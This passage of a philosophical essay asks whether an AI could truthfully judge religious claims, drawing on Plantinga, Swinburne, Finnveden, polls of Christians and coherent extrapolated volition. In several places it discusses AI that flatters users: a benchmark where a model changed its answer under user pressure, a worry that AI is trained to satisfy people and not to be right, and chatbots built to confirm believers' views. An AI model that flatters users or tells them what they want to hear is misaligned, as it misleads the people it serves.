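Finnveden suggests having AI look for cases where a person applies inconsistent standards to different arguments. Developers could test the AI the same way by giving it two equally good reports of miracles, one Christian and one Muslim, and checking that they shift its beliefs equally. That would catch favouritism between religions. It wouldn't settle what starting probability the AI should give miracles, since an AI could be consistent and still give every miracle one in a billion.

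### Knowing without an argument

Plantinga thinks Christians may not need this kind of evidence at all. He asks what gives a belief "warrant", his word for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge. Roughly, a belief has warrant if it comes from a mental faculty that is working as designed, in the sort of environment it was designed for, and if the design both aims at true beliefs and usually produces them. You don't infer that there is a table in front of you from other beliefs. Your eyes and brain work properly, so you just know it. As Swinburne summarises it, the argument about God then runs roughly like this:

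1. If there is a God, he probably designed people so that they would come to believe in him.
2. They could do so through a faculty that produces the belief directly, for example when they look at the night sky. Plantinga follows John Calvin in calling it the *sensus divinitatis*, or sense of the divine.
3. If the Christian creeds are true, the Holy Spirit also leads people who read the Bible or hear a sermon to believe their more specific doctrines.
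4. So if Christianity is true, Christians probably know that it is, even without arguments.
5. If there is no God, their belief probably comes from something that helps them cope with a hard life, and it isn't knowledge.

Plantinga concludes that Christian belief probably has warrant if and only if it is true. He doesn't claim to have shown that it is true. He is arguing against the critic who says, "I don't know whether Christianity is true, but I do know that it's irrational to believe it." In *Initial Statement of the Extended Model*, a passage of his book *Warranted Christian Belief*, he adds that someone who has read the latest objections, thought about them honestly and still believes may have violated no intellectual duty.

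Plantinga thinks that even the best arguments from public evidence don't make Christianity more likely than not. If he is right about that, and Christianity is true, many Christians know something that an AI relying on public evidence will decline to assert. The promise would then fail in the case that Christians care about.

An AI has probably read the Bible and more sermons than any person could, but it would share believers' source of conviction only if God produced the conviction in it. Plantinga's argument doesn't rule this out, but it gives us no reason to expect it either. On his account, God designed human minds, whereas a company designed the AI. If an AI began to insist, without giving any argument, that Jesus had risen, its developers couldn't tell whether the cause was grace or a fault in training, and they would probably retrain it.

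A Christian company could train the doctrine into its AI instead. If its staff know the doctrine is true, they might see this as no different from teaching it to a child. But a Muslim company could do the same with its own doctrine, and an outsider couldn't tell which company had passed on knowledge. Like the AI that recites a catechism, neither company's AI would be tracking the truth.

Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, worry that people will mistake AI-generated religious text for spiritual insight. They hold that knowledge within Christianity can't be separated from moral responsibility and the faith of a community. But the promise requires only that the AI assert the truth, not that it know God as a saint might. A detective can establish that someone was in love without having felt love himself.

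The AI could at least consider reports from people who say they have experienced God. Swinburne counts such reports as important evidence, though weaker than having the experience oneself. For example, the hiker's memory settles the matter for him, but his statement that he was hiking is weak evidence for anyone else, because a guilty man would probably say something similar. An AI can collect a million statements about God and still have nothing like the hiker's memory.

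### Disputed evidence

A Muslim can make Plantinga's argument too. If Islam is true, God probably gave people a way of knowing that it is. Karbasizadeh (2007), in *Critical Examination of Plantinga's Defense of Christian Exclusivism*, considers a believer called Faith, who relies on her religious experience and thinks that people of other religions are mistaken. He argues that her belief, even if true, has no warrant unless she has independent support for the claim that she has a special source of knowledge which they lack.

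That seems too strict for the hiker, who can't independently support his memory either. But nobody else has a memory that conflicts with his. If a second man remembered just as clearly being alone on the same path at the same time, both men should wonder whether their memories are right. Religious believers more often face this kind of conflict.

The idea of an inborn sense of God also has consequences that an AI could check. Perrine (2024) argues in *The Sensus Divinitatis and Non-theistic Belief* that if people have such a sense, the kinds of religious belief in the world and where they occur count against Christianity. Many people have lived and died in traditions with no single creator God. Plantinga can reply that sin has damaged the sense, but the more damage he allows, the less his account predicts about what people believe.

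Swinburne objects that Plantinga avoids the question people care about, whether Christianity is probably true given our evidence. For Swinburne, a person's evidence is whatever she believes without inferring it from something else. If a Christian believes in this way that God became man in Jesus, that claim is part of her evidence, while other people have only the fact that she believes it. Plantinga replies that, on this definition, a madman who is directly convinced that his head is made of glass is rational to think so. Plantinga would count only the beliefs that a person's reason produces when it is working properly. Anyone building an AI would have to choose one of these rules or find another, so that the AI doesn't treat a user's firm conviction as decisive evidence in one conversation and as a symptom of madness in the next.

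Scripture raises the same problem. An AI can read the Gospels as it reads any ancient document, asking who wrote them, when, and why. Or it can treat them as revelation, which would settle many questions at once. The Qur'an appeared about six centuries after the crucifixion, so a historian would give it little weight as evidence about the event. If God is its author, the delay doesn't matter. But the AI can't treat the Qur'an as revelation without first deciding whether Islam is true, and it would have the same difficulty with the Bible. Plantinga similarly says that academic critics of the Bible work from a different body of evidence than Christians do, so they don't refute a doctrine merely by finding it improbable.

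Swinburne answers that Christians can't settle disagreements among themselves by appealing to inner conviction. Many Christians of the past were as sure that God made the world in six literal days as others today are of the resurrection. The early theologians Origen and Augustine rejected that literal reading of Genesis, partly because ordinary evidence was against it. If ordinary evidence can show that a passage isn't literally true, Christians have to consider a historian's claim that the story of the empty tomb isn't literally true either.

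Swinburne also thinks ordinary evidence favours Christianity. He argues from the existence and order of the world to God, then to the likelihood that God would reveal himself and confirm the revelation with a miracle, then to the resurrection, and then to a Church that preserved what Jesus taught. Plantinga objects that the probability shrinks with each step. Seven steps with a probability of 0.9 each leave only about 0.48. Swinburne replies that the evidence for the later steps also supports the first, because we would expect records like those of Jesus's life if there is a God and not otherwise. This can raise the total a good deal. But a whole creed can never be more probable than its least probable doctrine, so it will always be easier for an AI to agree with a believer about God than about everything in the creed.

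He adds that no other religion began with a miracle supported by comparable historical evidence, and says that Muhammad worked none except, as people often say, the Qur'an itself. Many Muslims would dispute this, because they hold that no human could have written the Qur'an and have traditions about other miracles. An AI would have to judge this dispute before it could decide how much weight to give the comparison.

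### What "right" would mean

All of this assumes that Sam has made a claim that could be true and that its truth is what he cares about. Whether he has made such a claim depends on what his conviction is.

| What Sam's conviction is | Can it be right? | Is truth his standard? |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary belief | Yes | Yes |
| A religious credence | Yes | Perhaps not |
| Speech that states no facts | No | No |
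| A mixture | In part | In part |

If a believer has an ordinary belief, the promise means what it seems to mean. The only complication is that believers often accept doctrines they only half understand. Sperber's schoolgirl couldn't say what difference a fourth person of the Trinity would make. She is sure mainly that the Church teaches the truth. An AI that said "God is three persons in one" would be repeating her words. To tell her whether she was right, it would have to say whether the Church is a reliable source.

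The promise can still be meaningful if Sam has a religious credence in Van Leeuwen's sense because, as Van Leeuwen himself says, a mental state's truth depends on its content and not on the attitude. If Jesus is alive, a person who believes it as a plain fact and a person who holds it as a sacred part of his identity both have a true content. Showing that Sam can't be right would require a further argument about what his sentence means, and Van Leeuwen doesn't offer one.

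His theory does affect whether being right matters to Sam. Suppose a novelist invents a murder in a Lisbon hotel, and one just like it turns out to have happened. What she wrote is true, but we wouldn't congratulate her on being right, because she wasn't trying to describe a real murder. If Sam's conviction works like that, an AI could confirm it without giving him anything he was looking for. He might judge it by whether it keeps him loyal to his church or whether his pastor approves. But people can care about both truth and loyalty, and some evidence suggests that believers want their religious convictions to fit the facts, so the name we give Sam's attitude doesn't tell us what standard he uses.

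The promise fails altogether only if Sam's words state no facts. If "God is love" just declares that he intends to live lovingly, as Braithwaite thought, there is no *p* for the AI to assert. But the promise counts against this reading, because believers can easily understand "If God is love, the AI will say so", and someone who says that isn't declaring an intention to live lovingly.

A believer who treats his religion as a story worth living by is in between. An AI can easily agree with him about what happens in the story. But to tell him whether he is right to live by it, the AI would have to judge whether doing so is good for him.

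Sam may also combine these. He could believe in the resurrection as a plain fact, hold some other doctrines as credences, and use "God is love" mostly to remind himself how to behave. The promise would then apply to only some of what he says.

Sam's faith may also depend on a weaker claim than his creed. Swinburne thinks a Christian needs to believe only that there is quite a chance of reaching God and that the Christian way is the most likely to succeed. An AI that gave Christianity and Islam a probability of 0.2 each could truthfully tell Sam and his neighbour that each has quite a chance of being right, but not that each man's own religion is the most likely way to reach God.

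To find out which of these Sam means, the AI could ask him, "Are you saying that a man who was dead is now alive?" If he says yes, he has made a claim that is either true or false, whatever else he is doing when he says it in church.

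## Would believers accept the AI's verdict?

Suppose Sam confirms he means that a man who was dead is now alive, and the AI tells him that this almost certainly never happened. If the AI is right, the company's promise made sense and the company has kept it, but Sam can still refuse to believe the answer. Similarly, two neighbours may sincerely agree to let a surveyor settle their boundary, but the one who loses a metre of garden may then doubt the surveyor.

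### Agreeing before anyone knows the answer

Finnveden wants people to agree on AI-based methods before anyone knows which side the methods will favour. Finnveden calls this uncertainty a "veil of ignorance", a phrase the philosopher John Rawls used for people who choose fair rules without knowing what place they will have in society. While a Christian and an atheist don't know what a method will conclude, they can both judge it by how often it gets checkable questions right, and agree to give its conclusions significant weight. It may be too late to build that trust once the conclusions are known.

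Finnveden suggests using the time to spread good AI tools, so that people go on record as trusting them. Someone who has publicly called a method reliable may be more willing to accept its later conclusions. Most people can't check how a company trained its AI, so they would have to rely on the AI's track record or on people they trust. For Sam, those people probably include his pastor, who would also have to commit to trusting the AI before seeing its answer.

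For religion, the veil may already be too thin, because Sam can ask a chatbot about the resurrection tonight. *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026), a report by Barna, an American polling firm that specialises in faith, found that 73% of practising Christians were concerned about people losing their faith because of AI. Some may be worried about distraction or laziness, but anyone who already expects the AI to side with the atheists has little reason to accept it as a judge.

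Early trust can also go to the wrong AI. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* calls this "trust lock-in", where people come to rely on a tool that doesn't deserve it and the tool keeps recommending itself. Forethought still favours early adoption where the main obstacle is getting people to use a tool, since some tool will become established first anyway, but it wants outsiders to be able to audit the tools. Whether God exists is among the hardest questions to check, and Forethought worries most about questions whose answers nobody can check, because developers may end up training an AI to satisfy people instead of to be right.

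### Leaving the AI and keeping the faith

Finnveden's plan works only if people feel some loyalty to a method they have endorsed. Pessimists doubt that most people care that much about methods. A devout man may believe that Jesus is Lord, and may also agree that he should believe whatever he would conclude after learning more and thinking harder. If the two conflict, pessimists expect him to keep his faith and give up the method. They think that when a highly capable AI tells him his faith has no foundation, he will stop using it, and perhaps switch to one that is just as good at everything else but takes his side on religion. On this view, people who enjoy following arguments wherever they lead wrongly assume everyone else is like them.

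AI could also make it much easier to shut out outside ideas. Parents who want to shield their children now have to vet books and find like-minded families, and the children may have trouble finding work later. An AI could write novels for the children, teach them calculus without mentioning evolution, and read their messages. If AI also makes expert manipulation common in the outside world, the parents would have good reasons to want a filter. Finnveden shares part of this worry. He thinks some people may ask their AI assistants to protect them from being talked into views they now find reprehensible, even if those views are correct, and that some communities may press their members to do so.

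This is all conjecture, because nobody has yet observed how believers respond to an AI that they had good reason to trust above any human expert. But people are already building AIs designed to support believers' faith. Religion Unplugged's *New Study Shows Christians Trust AI For Their Spiritual Growth* describes AskPillar.ai, a planned service for questions about doubt, prayer and suffering that users "would otherwise take to generic AI". In Religion Unplugged's *Most Pastors Wary Of AI To Interpret Scripture, But Still Use Technology*, an executive at Gloo, a faith-technology company, urges pastors to choose tools "aligned to God's word".

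*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) used 555 moral dilemmas from seven religious traditions and one secular one to measure how well five leading models keep to a user's professed faith. Two AI systems, one of them among the five tested, scored each answer from −1 to 1 for how closely it followed the tradition's own texts. In every conversation, the user then pushed for a different answer. Telling the models in one line that the user was a practising Muslim raised the average score for Sunni Islam by half a point. In one conversation, a Catholic asked about assisted dying for a father with cancer, and GPT-5.6 Terra answered in line with Church teaching. When the user then asked it to set the faith aside and say what was sensible, it did, and its score fell from 1 to −1.

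An AI can help a Catholic live as a Catholic without saying anything false. But an AI that always scored 1 would have to keep giving Catholic advice even to a believer who asks what makes sense apart from religion, as Sam might if he began to doubt.

### Could anyone keep an honest AI out?

Optimists reply that a company that sells Sam a flattering chatbot can't stop him from ever talking to another one. Over a long life, most people would come across an honest assistant built to care about their welfare, by accident or out of curiosity. It could persuade Sam to keep in touch and go through his reasons over several years, so it wouldn't have to change his mind in one conversation. The experiments in which an AI talked people partly out of conspiracy theories give this view some support, although the participants had agreed to the conversation and none was defending a religion.

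Pessimists answer that Sam may be unable to tell an honest AI trying to change his mind from a dishonest one trying to get his money, so it would be sensible for him to have his own AI screen both. A filter strict enough to stop the dishonest AI may also stop the honest one, and Sam wouldn't know what he had missed. Pessimists seem right about filters, but they assume that Sam wants a strict one. If his neighbours, his children and his doctor all use an honest AI, he may find it hard to avoid hearing what it says.

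Others expect developers' own rules to prevent sealed communities. They argue that OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to be honest, so the best models couldn't be used to keep out the truth. But the rules would presumably let a school that chose OpenAI's models set a creationist point of view for its biology tutor, just as a diocese could set one for its chatbot. Pessimists add that it would be illiberal for a company to decide how much outside influence its customers must accept, when America lets parents teach their children at home. If people will pay for an AI that confirms what they believe, only a ban would keep it off the market.

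A narrower rule could let an AI teach from inside a religion but forbid it to tell outright lies or to stop a user from asking elsewhere. Parents could still limit what a ten-year-old reads, but the same software couldn't keep her from asking questions at 30. We can only guess whether any government or company would adopt such a rule, because that depends on politics.

### What each theory predicts

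If Sam stops trusting the AI and keeps his faith, that may not support Van Leeuwen, because someone with an ordinary belief could do the same for good reasons. Suppose Sam is 0.95 confident that Jesus rose and 0.8 confident that the AI is fair, meaning that it gets such questions right nine times in ten, whichever answer is true. If it isn't fair, he thinks its makers have biased it to deny every miracle. His suspicion isn't absurd, since Kadous and colleagues report that other researchers found that models treat religions unequally when people ask about joining or leaving them.

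The AI then says that Jesus didn't rise. By Bayes' theorem, Sam's confidence in the resurrection should fall from 0.95 to about 0.85, and his confidence that the AI is fair should fall from 0.8 to about 0.36. He now distrusts the AI and still believes, and he has done nothing irrational. If he had started out 0.99 confident that the AI was fair, his confidence in the resurrection should have fallen to about 0.70, and his confidence in the AI's fairness to about 0.93. So Finnveden's advice to build trust early could make a large difference for an ordinary believer, though Sam would still think that Jesus probably rose.

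If Sam's conviction is a religious credence, the verdict may not interest him. He could accept that the AI weighs historical evidence very well and still go to church on Sunday as usual. Or he could ask his pastor about the verdict and care more about the pastor's reply than about the AI's reasons. The prediction about the pastor is based on vulnerability to special authority, which Levy says Van Leeuwen no longer uses as a mark of religious credence. If Sam stormed off, that would be harder to reconcile with indifference. Van Leeuwen could say that the verdict challenged Sam's identity, but then his theory would allow for nearly any reaction.

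Whether Sam still lets the AI do his taxes might be more revealing. If he has concluded that it is biased about miracles, he can still trust it with his tax return. If he left out of loyalty to his church, he may not want to use it for anything. Researchers could give believers an unwelcome verdict in private and then see which other tasks they still trust the AI with. For a fair comparison, they would also need people who had received an unwelcome verdict on a cherished secular belief.

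Guan's reanalysis of data from Davoodi and Lombrozo's experiments offers some evidence on how a trusted source affects religious confidence. Participants considered a trusted expert who shared their belief but couldn't explain how it worked. On a seven-point scale, confidence in religious beliefs fell by 0.61, compared with 1.00 to 1.13 for scientific ones. But the expert had only admitted ignorance, which is quite different from an AI telling Sam he was wrong.

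A third kind of believer wouldn't ask for the verdict. On Buchak's account of faith, declining evidence can be rational if it would be inconclusive, even when it would take no effort to get. That gives Sam a reason not to ask, but no reason to disbelieve an answer he has already heard. If the evening news reported the AI's verdict on the resurrection, he could no longer avoid hearing it.

### What believers tell pollsters

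In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, 73% said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. About two-thirds said the same about judging whether two people could fall in love.

Barna got a more favourable answer from practising Christians that November. Some 48% said they would completely or somewhat trust AI with their spiritual growth, compared with 12% of Protestant pastors in a separate survey. About a third (34%) agreed that AI's spiritual advice is as trustworthy as a pastor's, but 83% worried that AI would misinterpret scripture. Pew Research Center asked the general public what AI should do, while Barna asked Christians what they would trust it with, so the two polls don't really conflict. Barna's research partner, Gloo, has a commercial interest in the subject.

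Barna also asked what AI should do with Bible passages that Christians interpret differently. The table combines figures from Barna's *How AI Is Shaping Bible Interpretation* with more exact ones from Mbah's *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds*.

| What AI should do with a disputed passage | Practising Christians | Pastors |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the main interpretations without choosing | 26% | 60% |
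| Say which interpretation is best | 26% | 10% |
| Give only the most widely accepted one | 20% | 5% |
| Not interpret it | 19% | 9% |

A quarter of practising Christians, then, would like a verdict on what the Bible means, which assumes that the Bible is worth obeying. None of these questions covers what they would do if an AI told them that the events in the Bible never happened.

Some believers look to religious authorities for help with AI. Barna found that about a third of practising Christians had used AI for spiritual or biblical questions in the past month, and that one in three wanted their pastor's guidance on it. Only about 12% of pastors felt equipped to give that guidance, according to Christianity Daily's *44% of Practicing Christians Use AI*. Their interest in pastoral guidance fits the prediction that a believer will let his pastor interpret the AI's verdict. It also fits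 Levy's view that people sensibly defer to those they trust, as they might ask an accountant about new tax software.

People who are more religious may consult AI more often. Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 Americans in two studies for *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*. The more often people prayed and attended services, the more often they asked a chatbot for moral advice, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. The main reason seems to be that they seek advice from many sources. When the researchers controlled for how often people consulted other sources, along with factors such as how much authority they gave AI, the link almost vanished in the first study and shrank by about 70% in the second. For these people AI is one adviser among many, so they could easily ignore it when it disagreed with the others. The surveys also concerned moral advice, and someone who asks a chatbot whether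 to forgive her sister may not want to ask it about God.

Some believers object to the machine's role, however accurate it is. Zheng and colleagues mention an AI "priest" on Catholic.com that lost its clerical title within two days of launch, after a public backlash. In interviews for *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026), some participants liked having an assistant from outside their social circle, because it seemed impartial and wouldn't embarrass them. Others doubted that it was impartial. One participant feared that debating with an AI might put it "between the user and God", a worry that better evidence of reliability wouldn't answer.

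### Deferring to a better-informed self

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is the proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. It relies on the principle that pessimists expect people to abandon. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains that the AI would act on these wishes only as far as most people's agreed. Where they differed, as they might over pizza toppings, it would let people choose for themselves. So if people would still disagree about religion after learning more and thinking faster, Sam might keep his church and his neighbour might keep his mosque.

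Arbital describes two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither will let the other program his preferred figure into an AI, but both can accept an AI that works out the mass from evidence. Arbital concedes that accepting such an AI is easier before it has answered, or if it never tells them the answer. The ancient Greeks might have built such a system, looked at the future it would bring about, and been horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. One suggested safeguard is to let a single person look and report only "proceed" or "stop". This might let an AI that acts on people's wishes keep its conclusions private, but an AI that promises to agree with Sam if he's right has to tell him what it concluded.

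The proposal also assumes that Sam would regard his better-informed self as an authority. If he is sure that Christianity is true, he should expect that self to be a better Christian. But a monk who has vowed obedience might say he hopes never to become a version of himself who had absorbed every argument against vows. He may think that knowledge and speed of thought are the wrong improvements, and that a wiser self would be humbler or closer to God. His objection doesn't necessarily come from fear of the truth.

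Critics of alignment research, the effort to make AI act on human values, say that it overlooks such people. Much of the field's support comes from the effective altruism movement, where 86% of respondents to a 2019 movement survey were atheist, agnostic or non-religious, while more than 80% of the world's people are religious. The critics say that researchers' examples of human values tend to be about staying alive or getting the right pizza, while a devout Buddhist may want to be free of such preferences. Religious people may also have a different idea of good reasoning, and put revelation or tradition ahead of open-mindedness. If so, "what you would want if you knew more" is not a neutral standard that everyone accepts.

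Some alignment researchers have the opposite worry, that an AI serving people's present values will lock them into beliefs they would have outgrown. They would prefer AI to encourage good reasoning without pushing particular conclusions, but they admit nobody has a full account of what good reasoning is. The critics point out that believers could see even encouragement to reason well as indoctrination.

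The critics also ask how an AI could learn to help a Christian reach heaven, since nobody reports back from there. The AI could still help Sam do what his church says will get him to heaven, but to know whether that would work, it would have to find out whether his church is right.
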